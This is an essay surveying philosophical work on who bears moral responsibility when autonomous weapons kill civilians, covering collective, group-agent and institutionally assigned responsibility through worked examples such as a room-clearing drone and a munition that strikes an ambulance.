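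Naumov and Tao (2025) study collective decision procedures mathematically in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They count people as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, they could have prevented it whatever anyone else did. They assume at first that everyone knows what the others have already done. Under that assumption, they prove that a procedure always leaves at least one person responsible if and only if, on every path it can take, somebody at some point has the power to settle the outcome either way.

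In one of their examples, a dean can decide a question alone or refer it to a committee of three for a vote. No committee member can guarantee either result, but the dean could have guaranteed either one by deciding alone, and is therefore responsible whatever the committee decides. The same would apply to a commander who could have decided on a strike alone but referred it to a panel.

Another example is the American Minuteman missile, which can be launched only if the president orders it and two officers turn their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have stopped it. If the president gives no order after an enemy attack, nobody is responsible for the failure to retaliate, because nobody could have guaranteed a launch. Requiring several people's approval may therefore leave nobody responsible for a failure to defend a town.

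By this definition, the dilemma creates no responsibility gap when a commander decides. But being able to prevent something is not enough to make someone blameworthy, as Naumov and Tao acknowledge for people who lack information. We cannot blame Bob for drawing the wrong straw, because he could not tell the straws apart. The commander also lacks information. He knows how to prevent the strike but has no reason to think he should, and refusing a justified strike might also lead to deaths. Unlike Bob, though, he could have discovered the officers' objections by also asking each of them, "Would you do it?" A commander who never asks this is arguably to blame for not knowing about them.

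The dilemma is harder to escape if no person combines the answers. Suppose the three officers enter their answers into a computer hours apart, and the program releases the weapon once it has three "yes" answers. Nobody is there to ask the extra question, but somebody set up the procedure. Jiang and Naumov call this person's responsibility *second-order*, meaning responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible for the outcome. If nobody reviews a conference paper because the chair did not assign it, the chair is responsible in this sense.

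Jiang and Naumov see this as an alternative to group responsibility, which they think may lead to a "circle of blame" among the members. If people act one after another and know what the others have done, their method always identifies an individual who is responsible, though it may be for a still higher order of responsibility. But that individual may be to blame for a bad procedure and not for the deaths.

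### Control by a collective

The philosopher Niël Conradie argued in 2023 that collective responsibility can close many of the gaps that autonomous military systems seem to open. He says that in complex hierarchies such as armies, a collective controls some outcomes that no individual controls, and he treats the discursive dilemma as a clear case of this.

Conradie means the kind of responsibility that justifies anger and sanctions. He thinks it requires what Fischer and Ravizza call *guidance control*, meaning that the process behind an action responds to reasons, including moral ones. An agent can also have this control over things it did not do itself. A magazine editor, for example, is accountable for what she let through as well as what she changed, even if she did not check every page. Conradie calls this *oversight control*, and a unit can have it over a weapon even if nobody approves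 individual attacks.

He then argues that the process need not take place inside one person. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, three men stand on a shore while ten children are drowning. Each man can save one child alone, but any two could launch a heavy raft and save all ten. No man has a duty to save all ten alone, because he can't, but the three have this duty together. If they launch the raft and save the children, Conradie says, the group controlled the outcome and deserves the praise.

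This example only weakly supports the idea of a group agent. The men have no organisation or procedures, so Miller could describe the rescue as an ordinary joint action whose collective end is to save the ten children. To show that a battalion is an agent in its own right, Conradie has to rely on the discursive dilemma or a general theory of organisations.

He distinguishes three contexts in which armed forces might use an autonomous system. In the first, a human directly controls the outcome, so the system's autonomy makes no moral difference. In the second, nobody oversees the system. Conradie compares this to a commander who releases war dogs into an area with no means of overseeing them. The army has trained the dogs for years to hunt enemy fighters and, as far as possible, to leave civilians alone, but they attack civilians. Conradie holds the commander responsible because releasing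 the dogs without oversight was already morally questionable. The same applies to whoever releases an autonomous system in this way, provided the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

In the third context, the system is part of a collective that includes humans, and the collective has oversight control over what the system does. Conradie expects most military systems to be used this way, and holds the collective responsible for the results. Even attacks by piloted aircraft can work like this. Oimann summarises Ekelhof's account of an F-16 that attacks a base with GPS-guided bombs. Other people validate the target and plan the mission before take-off, and the pilot mainly flies to the right area, enters the coordinates and releases the bombs. It seems more accurate to say that the air force decided to bomb the base than that the pilot did.

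The second and third contexts are harder to tell apart than the example of the dogs suggests. In the case of the lieutenant and the minibus, nobody could recall the munition, but her orders specified the target and her army had certified the weapon. If this is the second context, she is not to blame under the foreseeability condition, because she could not have known about the faulty sensor. If it is the third, the question is whether the army had oversight of a fault that the manufacturer's engineers never reported. An editor is not accountable for a sentence that the printer secretly added, and in the same way the blame here probably belongs to the manufacturer rather than the army. Conradie's theory allows a manufacturer to be blamed as a collective because companies have decision procedures too.

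### What Conradie assumes

Conradie openly assumes that groups can have beliefs, desires and intentions. He relies on *functionalism*, the view that a belief is any state that plays the role of a belief. If a battalion redirects its patrols because of a report of children in a village, much as a driver who learned about them would take another road, then on this view the battalion believes there are children in the village.

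He also assumes that groups can respond to moral reasons as moral reasons and have states that function like guilt and other reactions to blame. If a battalion investigates an attack, apologises and changes its rules, this may look like guilt. But Sparrow's point that punishment requires suffering seems to apply to groups as well as machines, since a battalion feels nothing beyond what its soldiers feel.

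Collins, in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights*, accepts that groups need something akin to sentience to be blameworthy, and argues that they acquire it from their members. This would distinguish a battalion from an autonomous weapon. It would also weaken the usual argument against group moral rights, which is that groups are not sentient.

### Machines as members

Functionalism raises a further difficulty. If a battalion can be an agent because its states play the right roles, the weapon might be one too. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes List's account of collective agency as the most systematic recent one. According to Oimann, List argued in 2021 that groups can qualify as responsible moral agents. Oimann also counts him among those who think it possible to hold artificial intelligence systems themselves responsible.

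Courtenage sees a parallel between companies and intelligent machines, since people create both for a purpose and both work out how best to achieve it. But he thinks designers undermine a machine's responsibility by determining the beliefs and desires on which it bases its choices, which he compares to covertly manipulating a person. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) similarly argues that robots' history would deprive them of the necessary autonomy even if they had all the capacities of a moral agent. Although legislators and generals design armies too, Courtenage thinks collectives are an exception because their choices depend on those of their human members. He concedes that a machine might be responsible if its designers specified little enough.

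Conradie takes a middle position and argues that the machine can be a member of the group but is never to blame as an individual. He adopts three conditions for membership. The members must be at least tacitly committed to the group's decision procedure, that procedure must be distinct from any one member's own way of deciding, and at least some members must act to carry out the decisions. A surveillance drone that chooses where to point its cameras can contribute to a platoon's decision without making it. Conradie suggests that the drone may count as "committed" if it has some discretion, people expect it to follow the platoon's decisions, and they would demand an explanation if it did not.

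He compares the machine to a psychopath who can identify what other people call moral reasons but does not appreciate their force. A group with such a member can still respond to moral reasons as a group, and can deserve blame if it fails to. This blame affects the machine only as a member, for example if the unit has to change how the machine works to do better in future.

It is not clear what we gain by calling the machine a member of the unit. The unit seems equally to blame for a wrongful attack whether the weapon is a member or a piece of equipment. Oimann describes a simpler alternative by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who compares a military robot to a child helping in the garden at a parent's request and under their supervision. In his view, the robot and the humans collaborate, but the humans are responsible because they initiate and supervise the work.

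Storrs-Fox worries that machine members might make a group unfit for blame. We do not consider a dog culpable for dirtying a carpet, because dogs cannot understand moral matters. A company can understand them through its human members, even if machines replace some of those members. But Storrs-Fox argues that a group is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply this moral understanding to that action, which requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about.

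An artillery battery might use software to find targets, choose among them and fire, while its soldiers guard the gate and run the kitchen. The soldiers would know right from wrong, but their work would not influence what the battery attacks. On Storrs-Fox's view, the battery would not be culpable for its attacks.

Storrs-Fox argues against the suggestion that we can instead blame the soldiers as a smaller group agent. He compares them to the left-handed employees of a company, who are not a group agent because they coordinate only as part of the whole company. Replacing all their right-handed colleagues with machines would not make them one. He thinks there will often be reason to require artificial agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups. He leaves open exactly which roles humans must fill for such a group to be culpable.

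His view poses a problem for the argument that control requires collective responsibility. If a unit can be responsible for an attack only when people in the unit played the right part in it, then the unit's responsibility depends on human control and cannot make up for a lack of it.

### The fairness objection

Even if a unit can be to blame, it may seem unfair to punish it, because the punishment will also affect soldiers who did nothing wrong. Conradie answers this objection by distinguishing blame, sanctions and burdens. *Blame* consists of anger or resentment towards the group, or a change in our relationship with it. *Sanctions* are penalties, such as a fine or a new duty to make amends. *Burdens* are the harmful effects of blame or sanctions on anyone. Where only the collective is responsible, blame and sanctions must be aimed at the collective, but the burdens may also fall on other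 people.

In Conradie's example, a military unit called the Detachment collectively decides to use autonomous cruise missiles. The missiles mistake several civilians for enemy soldiers and kill them. People gather to demand restitution and shout insults at members of the Detachment. Some of the members' families see this and suffer psychological harm. Conradie says this is not unfair to the families, because the insults were not aimed at them. Bullying the members' children, by contrast, would be wrong. Imprisoning a murderer who supports a family also harms the family, but few people think this is a reason to stop imprisoning murderers.

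This comparison works better for the families than for the members. The murderer is guilty, but in what Conradie calls a case of pure collective responsibility, no member is to blame as an individual. Yet the crowd directs its insults at the members. Conradie answers that the crowd blames them only in their role as members, but this may be little comfort to an officer who argued against using the missiles.

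Conradie also limits membership of the responsible collective to people who are part of the process by which the group responds to reasons, so the collective may be much smaller than the whole organisation. If Google released a product that spied on its users, the collective would consist only of those who planned the release, those who carried it out and those in the process who could have prevented it but did not. Similarly, soldiers who know nothing of a committee's decision to deploy a weapon, and cannot intervene, are not members unless they help to implement the decision. This exception is harsh because it makes an operator who launches the weapon a member even if they have never heard of the committee.

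### Soldiers who cannot leave

Conradie says that members who oppose what the collective does must leave it, because voting against a decision does not end their membership. Leaving means withdrawing from the collective's decision procedure, which does not necessarily require them to give up their jobs. If a member of a military committee resigns in protest against the deployment of a weapon and does what she can to oppose it from outside, she is no longer responsible. But an employee who stays only because he has to feed his children remains implicated, even if his regret improves our opinion of his character.

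Soldiers may be unable to do either of these things. A staff officer can request a transfer, but her superiors can refuse it. A conscript who walks away may be guilty of desertion. Conradie could reply that a soldier can still withdraw from the decision procedure by refusing to take part, whatever the punishment. We might expect a soldier to refuse if the attack is obviously criminal. But many wrongful attacks do not look wrongful beforehand, and an army can hardly function if everyone who has doubts withdraws.

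He could also say that a soldier who remains a member suffers no injustice, because only the unit is to blame. But if membership matters so little, a rule limiting it does little to protect innocent people.

The rule could also discourage useful dissent. An officer who thinks a weapon is too dangerous can escape responsibility by leaving the committee, but she might prevent more deaths by staying and arguing for a smaller search area. A fairer rule would excuse members who used whatever means they had to object, such as recording an objection or passing on a warning. Armies could then protect soldiers from unfair blame by giving them more ways to object.

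### The military-industrial complex

In 2021, Isaac Taylor proposed assigning responsibilities to a much larger group, the military-industrial complex, and to group agents within it. The complex is the network of armed forces, government bodies and arms companies that develops and uses weapons. Taylor accepted that individuals cannot answer for everything autonomous weapons do, but thought his proposal might close this responsibility gap, or at least reduce its harms, and so make the weapons permissible in more cases. He has since criticised the idea that collective responsibility can fill the gap.

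In the valley case, for example, a group this large would include both the engineers and the intelligence staff, which no single unit does. But Conradie doubts that all the designers, investors, sellers and users of a weapon can form a collective agent, because they have no common decision procedure, even if each company and armed force among them has its own. If he is right, we cannot say that the complex knew about the danger just because some of its parts knew about the lorries and others knew about the fault.

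One answer is that a group can be held responsible before it is an agent. According to a short online commentary on Taylor's paper, *Who is Responsible for Killer Robots*, Taylor takes up an idea from List and Pettit and compares such a group to a child. Parents may hold a child responsible before the child fully understands what they have done, because this helps the child learn to be responsible. On this view, we can hold the military-industrial complex responsible only if doing so will push it to become an agent, ideally by changing how it is organised. For example, an army and its suppliers might set up a joint office to collect reports of strange attacks. One objection in the commentary is that those who become moral agents only to avoid punishment may not turn out to be good ones.

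This justification concerns the future. It gives us a reason to treat the complex as if it were to blame for the farm workers' deaths, but does not show that it is to blame. Oimann distinguishes what Taylor calls a *remedial gap*, where someone is needed only to put things right, from a responsibility gap, where someone is needed who deserves punishment. Taylor's proposal seems more likely to close a remedial gap than a responsibility gap.

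## Responsibility assigned by institutions in advance

Taylor wants to hold the military-industrial complex responsible because this may change how it behaves, whether or not it deserves blame. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, applies similar reasoning to all the people and companies involved with an autonomous weapon. Smith, a philosopher at the US Naval Academy, thinks we find responsibility gaps because we look for somebody whose own conduct makes them deserve blame. He proposes that institutions assign responsibility instead, and that a person is responsible when an institution fairly assigns it to them.

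Smith models his treatment of responsibility for a weapon's failures on John Rawls's theory of distributive justice. Rawls thought that a just society sets up fair rules, and that people are entitled to whatever income they receive under those rules. He did not think that it works out what each person deserves and then pays them that amount.

Smith calls this a collective conception of responsibility. The collective part is the system of rules, which assigns each person or company a separate share of responsibility. This differs from both joint responsibility and group-agent responsibility. Smith describes his view as a supplement to individual responsibility, not a replacement for it.

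### A drone clears a room

In Smith's example, a drone enters a room ahead of a team of soldiers to check that it is safe. Its algorithm classifies someone inside as a combatant in a split second, and the drone kills that person. Smith gives three arguments for letting institutions assign responsibility in such cases.

The *unfair burden* argument is that some moral principles demand more knowledge or coordination than we can reasonably expect of individuals. Smith borrows Rawls's example of a rule that people may trade freely as long as they leave "enough and as good" for others. In a small village, people might know whether a purchase obeys this rule, but nobody could in a large economy. Similarly, the drone combines radar and laser measurements much faster than its commander can follow. Even if the algorithm could produce an explanation, it would come too late. An individualist like Wood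 would answer that the commander can still decide not to send the drone in. But to decide this well, she has to rely on what its designers and testers tell her.

Smith's argument from *agential influence* is that institutions shape the people whose choices we judge. We stopped memorising phone numbers when phones began to store them. A commander who always has a drone will likewise start to see buildings through its sensors and feel less capable without it. The people who designed the drone and wrote the doctrine for using it therefore influence what she notices and which options she considers. It would be odd to judge her decision at a building's door without also judging the decisions they made.

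The *collective values* argument is that only institutions can achieve certain things. The soldiers need to trust that other people tested the drone properly. The civilians in the building need assurance that nobody will shoot them, which one decent soldier can't give because someone else may lead the next patrol. Smith admits that many of these considerations apply to armed forces in general, but thinks autonomous weapons make them more pressing.

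### Dividing up the consequences

To work out how institutions should distribute responsibility, Smith first separates the ways we hold people accountable, which include criminal liability, civil liability, career consequences and social disapproval. Institutions can then hold different parties accountable in different ways, rather than having to choose between the designer and the commander. For example, the designer's company might compensate the victims, the commander's career might suffer, and somebody else might be criminally liable.

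To make the distribution of responsibility fair, Smith uses Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. They know how the whole system works, from political oversight and design to training and deployment, but not whether they will be a lieutenant, a general or a contractor.

Smith does not work out a full distribution, but an invented case shows what one might look like. Suppose the drone kills a caretaker who is holding a torch in a dark room. An inquiry finds that the contractor had tested the drone only in well-lit rooms. A general had cut the training course from four weeks to one so that his troops could have the drones sooner. The lieutenant had skipped the loudspeaker warning that her orders required. The rules might then assign the following consequences:

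| | Criminal | Civil | Career or business | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Only for staff who falsified tests | Compensates the family | Cannot bid for the next contract | An official report names the company |
| General | Only if he concealed earlier deaths | None | Loses his command | Must explain his decision in public |
| Lieutenant | Only if she intended to harm civilians or knowingly took an excessive risk | None | Repeats her training and waits a year for promotion | The report withholds her name |

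People who might turn out to be the lieutenant would reject a rule that sends her to prison and lets the contractor keep its profits. They would want the contractor and the general to lose something too if they gave her an unreliable drone. But people who might turn out to be the general would not excuse her entirely, because they would be penalized for carelessness that only she could have prevented.

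The veil does not settle every detail, such as whether the lieutenant should wait one year or two for promotion. A more serious problem is that everyone behind Smith's veil has a place in the system that makes and uses the drone, while the caretaker does not. The others might all agree on mild penalties, since any of them could be the person punished but none could be the person shot. Smith reduces this danger by requiring the distribution to serve the relevant ethical values, which include protecting civilians. It might be simpler to put the caretaker behind the veil too.

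### How much error civilians could accept

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, consider what civilians could reasonably accept. They start with the *tolerance level* of an engineered system, meaning how reliable it ought to be. If a 7-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge collapses because its concrete contained too much sand, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources.

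Simpson and Müller divide responsibility for autonomous weapons in the same way. Public authorities must regulate the weapons, engineers must build them to the required standard, and commanders must use them only within the stated limits. Anyone who neglects their duty is to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone fulfils their duty, the weapon may still kill some civilians, perhaps one for every hundred combatants, and nobody is to blame for those deaths.

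Simpson and Müller allow such deaths only if the weapons expose civilians to less risk than an army of humans would, and if the risk is as low as technology permits. To defend this, they compare two policies for a population of 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which means 40 expected deaths. The first policy almost eliminates the risk for 19 million people but makes it five times higher for the other million. It reduces the expected deaths to 11, but it is still unfair to that million. The second eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer, and the expected deaths fall to 10. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble the second policy, benefiting the army's own soldiers most but also the enemy's civilians.

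This comparison assumes that the war will be fought with or without autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the separate objection that such weapons may make governments more willing to go to war, in which case civilians could be worse off overall.

Their approach also requires somebody to record how often failures occur. A single case, such as one patient hallucinating after taking a malaria drug or a drone killing one caretaker, does not show that failures are too frequent. A single error rate is not enough either, because reliability can vary with conditions. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that a rifle may jam more often in a desert than in a temperate forest. A standard for the drone would likewise have to cover both dark and bright rooms.

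### Duties throughout a weapon's life

The table has only three rows, but many more people make decisions that affect how a weapon behaves. In *It Takes a Village*, Jayanti and Avin (2024) set out to test the British government's claim that its existing procedures are sufficient for autonomous weapons. They invented a case in which a British autonomous weapon kills a civilian during an extraction mission in Egypt, and interviewed 18 experts from fields such as military strategy, procurement, law and robotics as if for a parliamentary inquiry. They asked the experts who should be accountable and what they would need to know to decide.

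The interviews identified decisions at eight stages, from establishing that the armed forces need the weapon to reporting on how it performed. For example, testers choose which unexpected situations to simulate, and procurement officials weigh cost against performance. Designers decide what information the operator sees, which Jayanti and Avin consider a highly political choice in war. Like Ekelhof, they conclude that the debate focuses too much on the final decision to attack. Smith's veil should include the positions of the people who make all these decisions. However, the 18 interviews were about a hypothetical death, so they cannot show that giving these people explicit duties would prevent deaths in practice.

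Duties also need someone to enforce them. Verdiesen (2024), in a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, develops a framework for "comprehensive human oversight" with her colleagues. It treats accountability as a relationship between someone who must explain their conduct and a forum that can question them, judge their answers and perhaps impose consequences. By this standard, somebody must be entitled to ask the general in the table why he shortened the course, and a public statement from him would not be enough.

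The framework is a grid of nine boxes, with rows for the technology, the people who work with it and the institutions that govern it, and columns for the periods before, during and after a weapon's use. Many of the boxes are easy to fill for the Dutch armed forces. Before a mission, a mandate and rules of engagement limit what they may do. After each use of a weapon, the military police pass a report to the public prosecution service. But when the weapon is autonomous, two of the boxes for the period during its use remain empty, because nobody controls the particular actions it takes to pursue its goal and no independent institution monitors it.

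Secrecy could weaken oversight after the attack as well. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) warns that a state could collect all the evidence needed to attribute an attack and disclose none of it at home. It notes that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive secret material, so a government can inform the legislature without revealing the evidence to the enemy.

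### Who is responsible for the assignment

Smith's proposal assumes that someone will set up fair institutions and correct them when they fail. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) argues that this task belongs to everyone. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. This responsibility is joint and prospective, and it comes before anyone's particular duties.

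Buddeberg combines it with the American philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. Young argued that everyone who takes part in processes that produce injustice shares responsibility for changing them, though not to the same degree, because some have more power than others. Buddeberg adds that we must keep re-examining the rules by which we judge one another.

Buddeberg discusses military uses of artificial intelligence only briefly, but her account applies to the drone. An engineer who notices that nobody has the job of testing it in the dark should raise the matter so that somebody gets the job. She can't excuse herself by saying that it isn't her job either. Buddeberg also thinks that people affected by an action, or others on their behalf, may demand reasons for it. The caretaker's neighbours would therefore have a say in the rules, which Smith's veil does not give them.

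When everybody has a duty, people easily leave it to others. Buddeberg herself doubts that everyone involved is aware of this responsibility or acts on it. Like Apel, she thinks people can set up institutions to take on part of the task, and those institutions will again need a fair way to divide it.

### Closing the gap or renaming it

Suppose nobody in the drone case did anything wrong. The contractor tested the drone in the dark, the general kept the four-week course, and the lieutenant gave the warning. The drone kills the caretaker anyway. An institution can still make the contractor pay and delay the lieutenant's promotion, but this does not make either of them deserve blame. Kiener argued that a commander's declaration cannot make blame fitting, and the same seems true of a rule that other people have written for her. If so, Smith has identified someone to penalise and called that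 person responsible, but has not closed the responsibility gap.

*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports a similar worry from the philosopher John Danaher, that if a rule makes human commanders answer for everything their robots do, the resulting punishments may not match what people think anyone deserves. He also thinks such a rule would be hard to impose on fragmented organisations. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, count holding the wrong person liable as one kind of liability gap, so on their definition an unfair assignment would open a gap even if it was meant to close one.

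Smith replies that the objection relies on the conception of responsibility he wants us to give up. He would assign accountability because doing so is fair and effective, not because it matches what each person morally deserves, and he claims that this "dissolves" the problem. Similarly, people can owe tax without having done anything to deserve the bill, because it is enough that a fair system has assigned it to them.

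This is a good defence of making the contractor pay compensation, and perhaps of career penalties, which people accept when they take up a post. It is much weaker for criminal convictions and public condemnation, because these imply the person did something wrong, and choosing whom to convict by a fair procedure does not make that true. Drawing lots between the general and the lieutenant would also treat them equally, but would give no reason to think the loser was guilty.

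Smith could use his own distinctions and reserve convictions and condemnation for people who are at fault, as the table does. But then there is nobody to convict or condemn when everyone has behaved well. This matters because, as *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out, writers on the responsibility gap mean different things by "responsibility". An institution can easily decide in advance who will have Kiener's duty to explain oneself, but it cannot provide the deserved punishment that concerns Sparrow when nobody deserves to be punished.

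Simpson and Müller are more willing to accept this result. They say that legal liability does not imply blame, that nobody is to blame for some of the deaths, and that using the weapons can still be permissible if they make civilians safer. They reject Sparrow's claim that somebody must be responsible for every death in war, whereas Smith keeps the word "responsible" but changes its meaning.

Assigning responsibility in advance can at least make such cases rarer. If nobody has the job of testing drones in the dark, it may be hard to blame anyone for the missing test, but once a named engineer has the job, neglecting it is a fault. Miller's redesign of military roles works the same way.

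### Effects on control

Under Smith's scheme, the drone still decides in a split second once it is in the room, and the lieutenant still cannot stop it. The scheme can therefore improve control only through what people do earlier.

Assigning responsibility in advance can change a contractor's incentives. Suppose that testing a drone in dark rooms would cost the contractor $200,000 and prevent, on average, one death during the drone's service life. A contractor that pays nothing for such deaths saves money by skipping the tests. If it must pay $1 million for each death, skipping the tests would cost it, on average, $800,000 more than running them. But if the tests would prevent only a tenth of a death on average, they would save it $100,000 in expected compensation, so it would skip them unless it also risked losing the next contract.

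Smith describes teaching military ethics to future officers, who learn that they must take responsibility for preventing atrocities. He has also seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics. These simulations indirectly influence what equipment the officers will have, but they contain no civilians. The consultants' contribution is too indirect for anyone to blame them personally for a particular death, so they have little reason to add civilians. A rule that made them accountable for this omission could change the weapons long before a lieutenant had to use one. This is only an anecdote, but blaming people after an attack would probably never address the problem it describes.

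Assigning responsibility in advance also helps meet part of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. The programmers in their example would learn that they share responsibility for how the weapon is used, but the commanders would not learn how the weapon works.

The threat of penalties can also make control worse. An engineer who expects to lose her job over a fault may hide it, and a lieutenant who fears blame may leave a drone behind even when it would be safer for civilians than a nervous soldier with a rifle. Custers and colleagues suggest separating the duty to report a problem from the duty to solve it. Under such a rule, an engineer who reported that the drone failed in the dark would have fulfilled her duty, even if the company ignored her.

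Penalties after an attack improve later control only if the lessons reach the people who prepare the next attack. The results of Dutch mission reviews often do not influence the next mandate, because the Dutch government conducts the reviews while the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three functions. Assigning responsibility in advance plainly serves one of them, accountability, and may serve another by encouraging better testing, which could prevent some failures. But it does not serve the third, which is to put a moral agent in charge of the decision to kill a particular person. Anyone who thinks control requires this will find even a perfectly fair distribution of responsibility insufficient.

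## The case that collective responsibility does not fill the gap

In 2021, Isaac Taylor thought that assigning responsibility to the military-industrial complex might close the gap that autonomous weapons open. Three years later, he examined the broader claim that a group might be morally responsible for a high-stakes decision made with artificial intelligence when no individual can be. If so, we would have less to fear from such decisions. Taylor concludes that collective responsibility is of limited use. He finds that some existing philosophical models of it do not apply to these decisions. Even where a group is responsible, he argues, this is not enough to remove the problems that people often associate with having nobody responsible.

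Taylor doubts that a group is responsible, and that blaming it would help much even if it were. Conradie's argument that a military collective can control a weapon addresses only the first doubt. Wood, replying to Taylor, thinks the question of group responsibility seldom arises, because some person nearly always decides to deploy the weapon.

### Three kinds of group

Whether a model of collective responsibility applies depends largely on how the group is organised. The philosopher Stephanie Collins classifies groups in this way when she asks who is responsible for the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a huge area of floating plastic that no single consumer, company or government caused. Her answers can be summarised as follows:

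| Group | What unites its members | Can it cause an outcome? | Can it have duties? | Can it be to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | Only a shared feature, such as using plastic | Yes | No | No |
| Teleological | A common goal, towards which they respond to each other | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Agential | A procedure for making decisions as a group | Yes | Yes, within its abilities | Yes, if it can respond to moral reasons |

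We can test this classification on a weapon's supply chain. Suppose a software company writes a program that recognises vehicles in images, partly using open-source code from volunteers. A manufacturer builds the program into a loitering munition. A procurement agency buys the munition, a brigade issues it, and an operator launches it at a column of armoured vehicles. It is snowing, and the munition destroys an ambulance. The company had trained the program on pictures taken in summer, but nobody further down the chain knew this.

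The volunteers may never have met or had a common aim, which would make them a diffuse group. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the maker of an autonomous system may be a scattered software collective of this kind. It may have no central structure, and its programmers may know little about the field in which others use the system.

Collins argues that even a diffuse group can cause something. She relies on a theory of causation by Christian List and Peter Menzies, who use the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, the cause is that the target is red, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet one too. Similarly, the garbage patch would still exist without any particular bottle maker, so the cause is the whole group of plastics users. If every available program made the same mistake in snow, a different supplier would not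 have saved the ambulance, so the cause would be the suppliers as a group.

But those suppliers never decided anything as a group. Collins thinks a group can be blamed only if its decision, intention or attempt helped cause the outcome, and can have a duty only if it could make such a decision in future. A diffuse group like this meets neither condition, so showing that the group caused the outcome does not give us anyone to blame.

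### Groups with a goal but no procedure

The manufacturer, the procurement agency and the brigade are more closely connected. They all want the munition to hit armoured vehicles, and each adjusts its work to what the others do. Collins would call them a teleological group if they have no procedure for making decisions together.

She imagines a charity and a government agency cleaning up the garbage patch. The charity has started in the west, so the agency starts in the east. They cooperate, but any "decision" by the pair is only the charity's decision added to the agency's. She contrasts the pair with a company board, which can form a view of its own. Half of the board's members want to call the patch "regrettable" and half "deplorable", so they compromise on "awful", a word that none of them would have chosen alone.

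Collins therefore denies that teleological groups have duties. She is also attracted to the view that nobody can be to blame for an outcome without having had a duty to avoid it. If so, such groups cannot be to blame either. Some philosophers think these groups can be to blame, because their members rely on each other and encourage each other's efforts. Collins replies that these philosophers must either accept that the groups have duties or abandon the link between duty and blame.

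This objection does not apply to Miller's theory, because he places joint responsibility on the participants and not on an additional agent. Collins, too, allows that individual members can be to blame for making themselves part of a group that causes harm, but she does not think this commits her to blaming each of them for the entire harm. This kind of blame is also harder to apply to weapons than to plastic, because helping to arm a brigade that is defending its country may be permissible even if one of its munitions later hits an ambulance.

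The philosophers Larry May and Torbjörn Tännsjö offer a model that seems better suited to supply chains. They think even a loosely structured group of people can be morally responsible for failing to act together. The group doesn't need a decision procedure, since its fault may be that it did not adopt one. On this view, the four organisations might be to blame for never setting up a way to exchange warnings. This is plausible if they knew of each other and could all see the need, but much less plausible for the volunteers, who may not know that their code is in a weapon.

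### Organisations and the limits of their power

On Collins's account, each of the four organisations could be to blame because each has a decision procedure. But she describes several conditions that limit this.

An organisation causes a harm only if the harm depends on the organisation itself and not just on someone who works there. In Collins's example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP as a group would not have caused the spill if it had depended on one employee acting outside his or her role, but would have if BP's oversight had made some such disaster almost inevitable. Likewise, the brigade is not the cause if one technician disabled a weather warning against orders, but it may be if technicians routinely did so.

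The organisation must also be able to respond to moral reasons. Suppose the software company's fault reports have boxes for speed and accuracy but nowhere to mention ambulances. If its procedures really prevent staff from raising moral concerns, Collins thinks we cannot hold the company itself morally responsible. A company could then avoid blame by adopting procedures that block moral objections, which is an awkward result. We can blame the managers who designed the procedures, but that is individual responsibility rather than collective responsibility.

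Finally, organisations can act only through their members and within their powers. Collins points out that an intergovernmental organisation can assign states only the roles they have allowed it to assign. In the ambulance case, the brigade can keep the munition out of the snow but cannot retrain the program. The company can do that but cannot ground the munition. Each organisation can answer for its own part, but none controls the combination, so the problem of many hands recurs with organisations in place of individuals.

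Da Silva discusses cases in which adding up shares of responsibility seems to fall short, such as the crash of a passenger plane into Mount Erebus in Antarctica. Several individuals were responsible, but on leading theories even their joint responsibility does not seem to account for all the harm. Organisations are larger and richer candidates for responsibility than individuals, but their shares may not cover all the harm either.

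### Costs that remain

Suppose the defender is right that the brigade is to blame. Taylor still doubts whether this removes the problems that a responsibility gap causes. Sparrow describes several: relatives do not learn who was responsible and why, the dead are treated without respect, and nobody faces a trial that might deter others. Danaher adds that people who want deserved punishment will find nobody to punish. The brigade's responsibility affects each of these problems differently.

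The brigade can explain itself and apologise to the families, which is valuable. But the officer who speaks for it may have had no influence over which target the munition selected. *Find the Gap* raises this problem for heavily automated organisations and compares their members to a helpless airline employee. Even in a virtuous organisation, members may lack the power to respond properly to a victim's feelings about the harm.

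Compensation may also fail to reach the families. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, observes in a Future of Life Institute article that the US military could sue the supplier of a bad product, but a wrongly targeted victim has "no real legal recourse". The organisations in the chain could therefore argue over who should pay for the munition while the ambulance driver's family receives nothing.

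The loss of deserved punishment is harder to remedy. A group can fill the gap only if it can be responsible when its members are not, a view that *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019) calls the "autonomy thesis". But if the soldiers in the brigade are not responsible, they do not deserve any punishment they feel. Some relatives may welcome the brigade's dissolution, but it will not satisfy the demand for a guilty person to punish.

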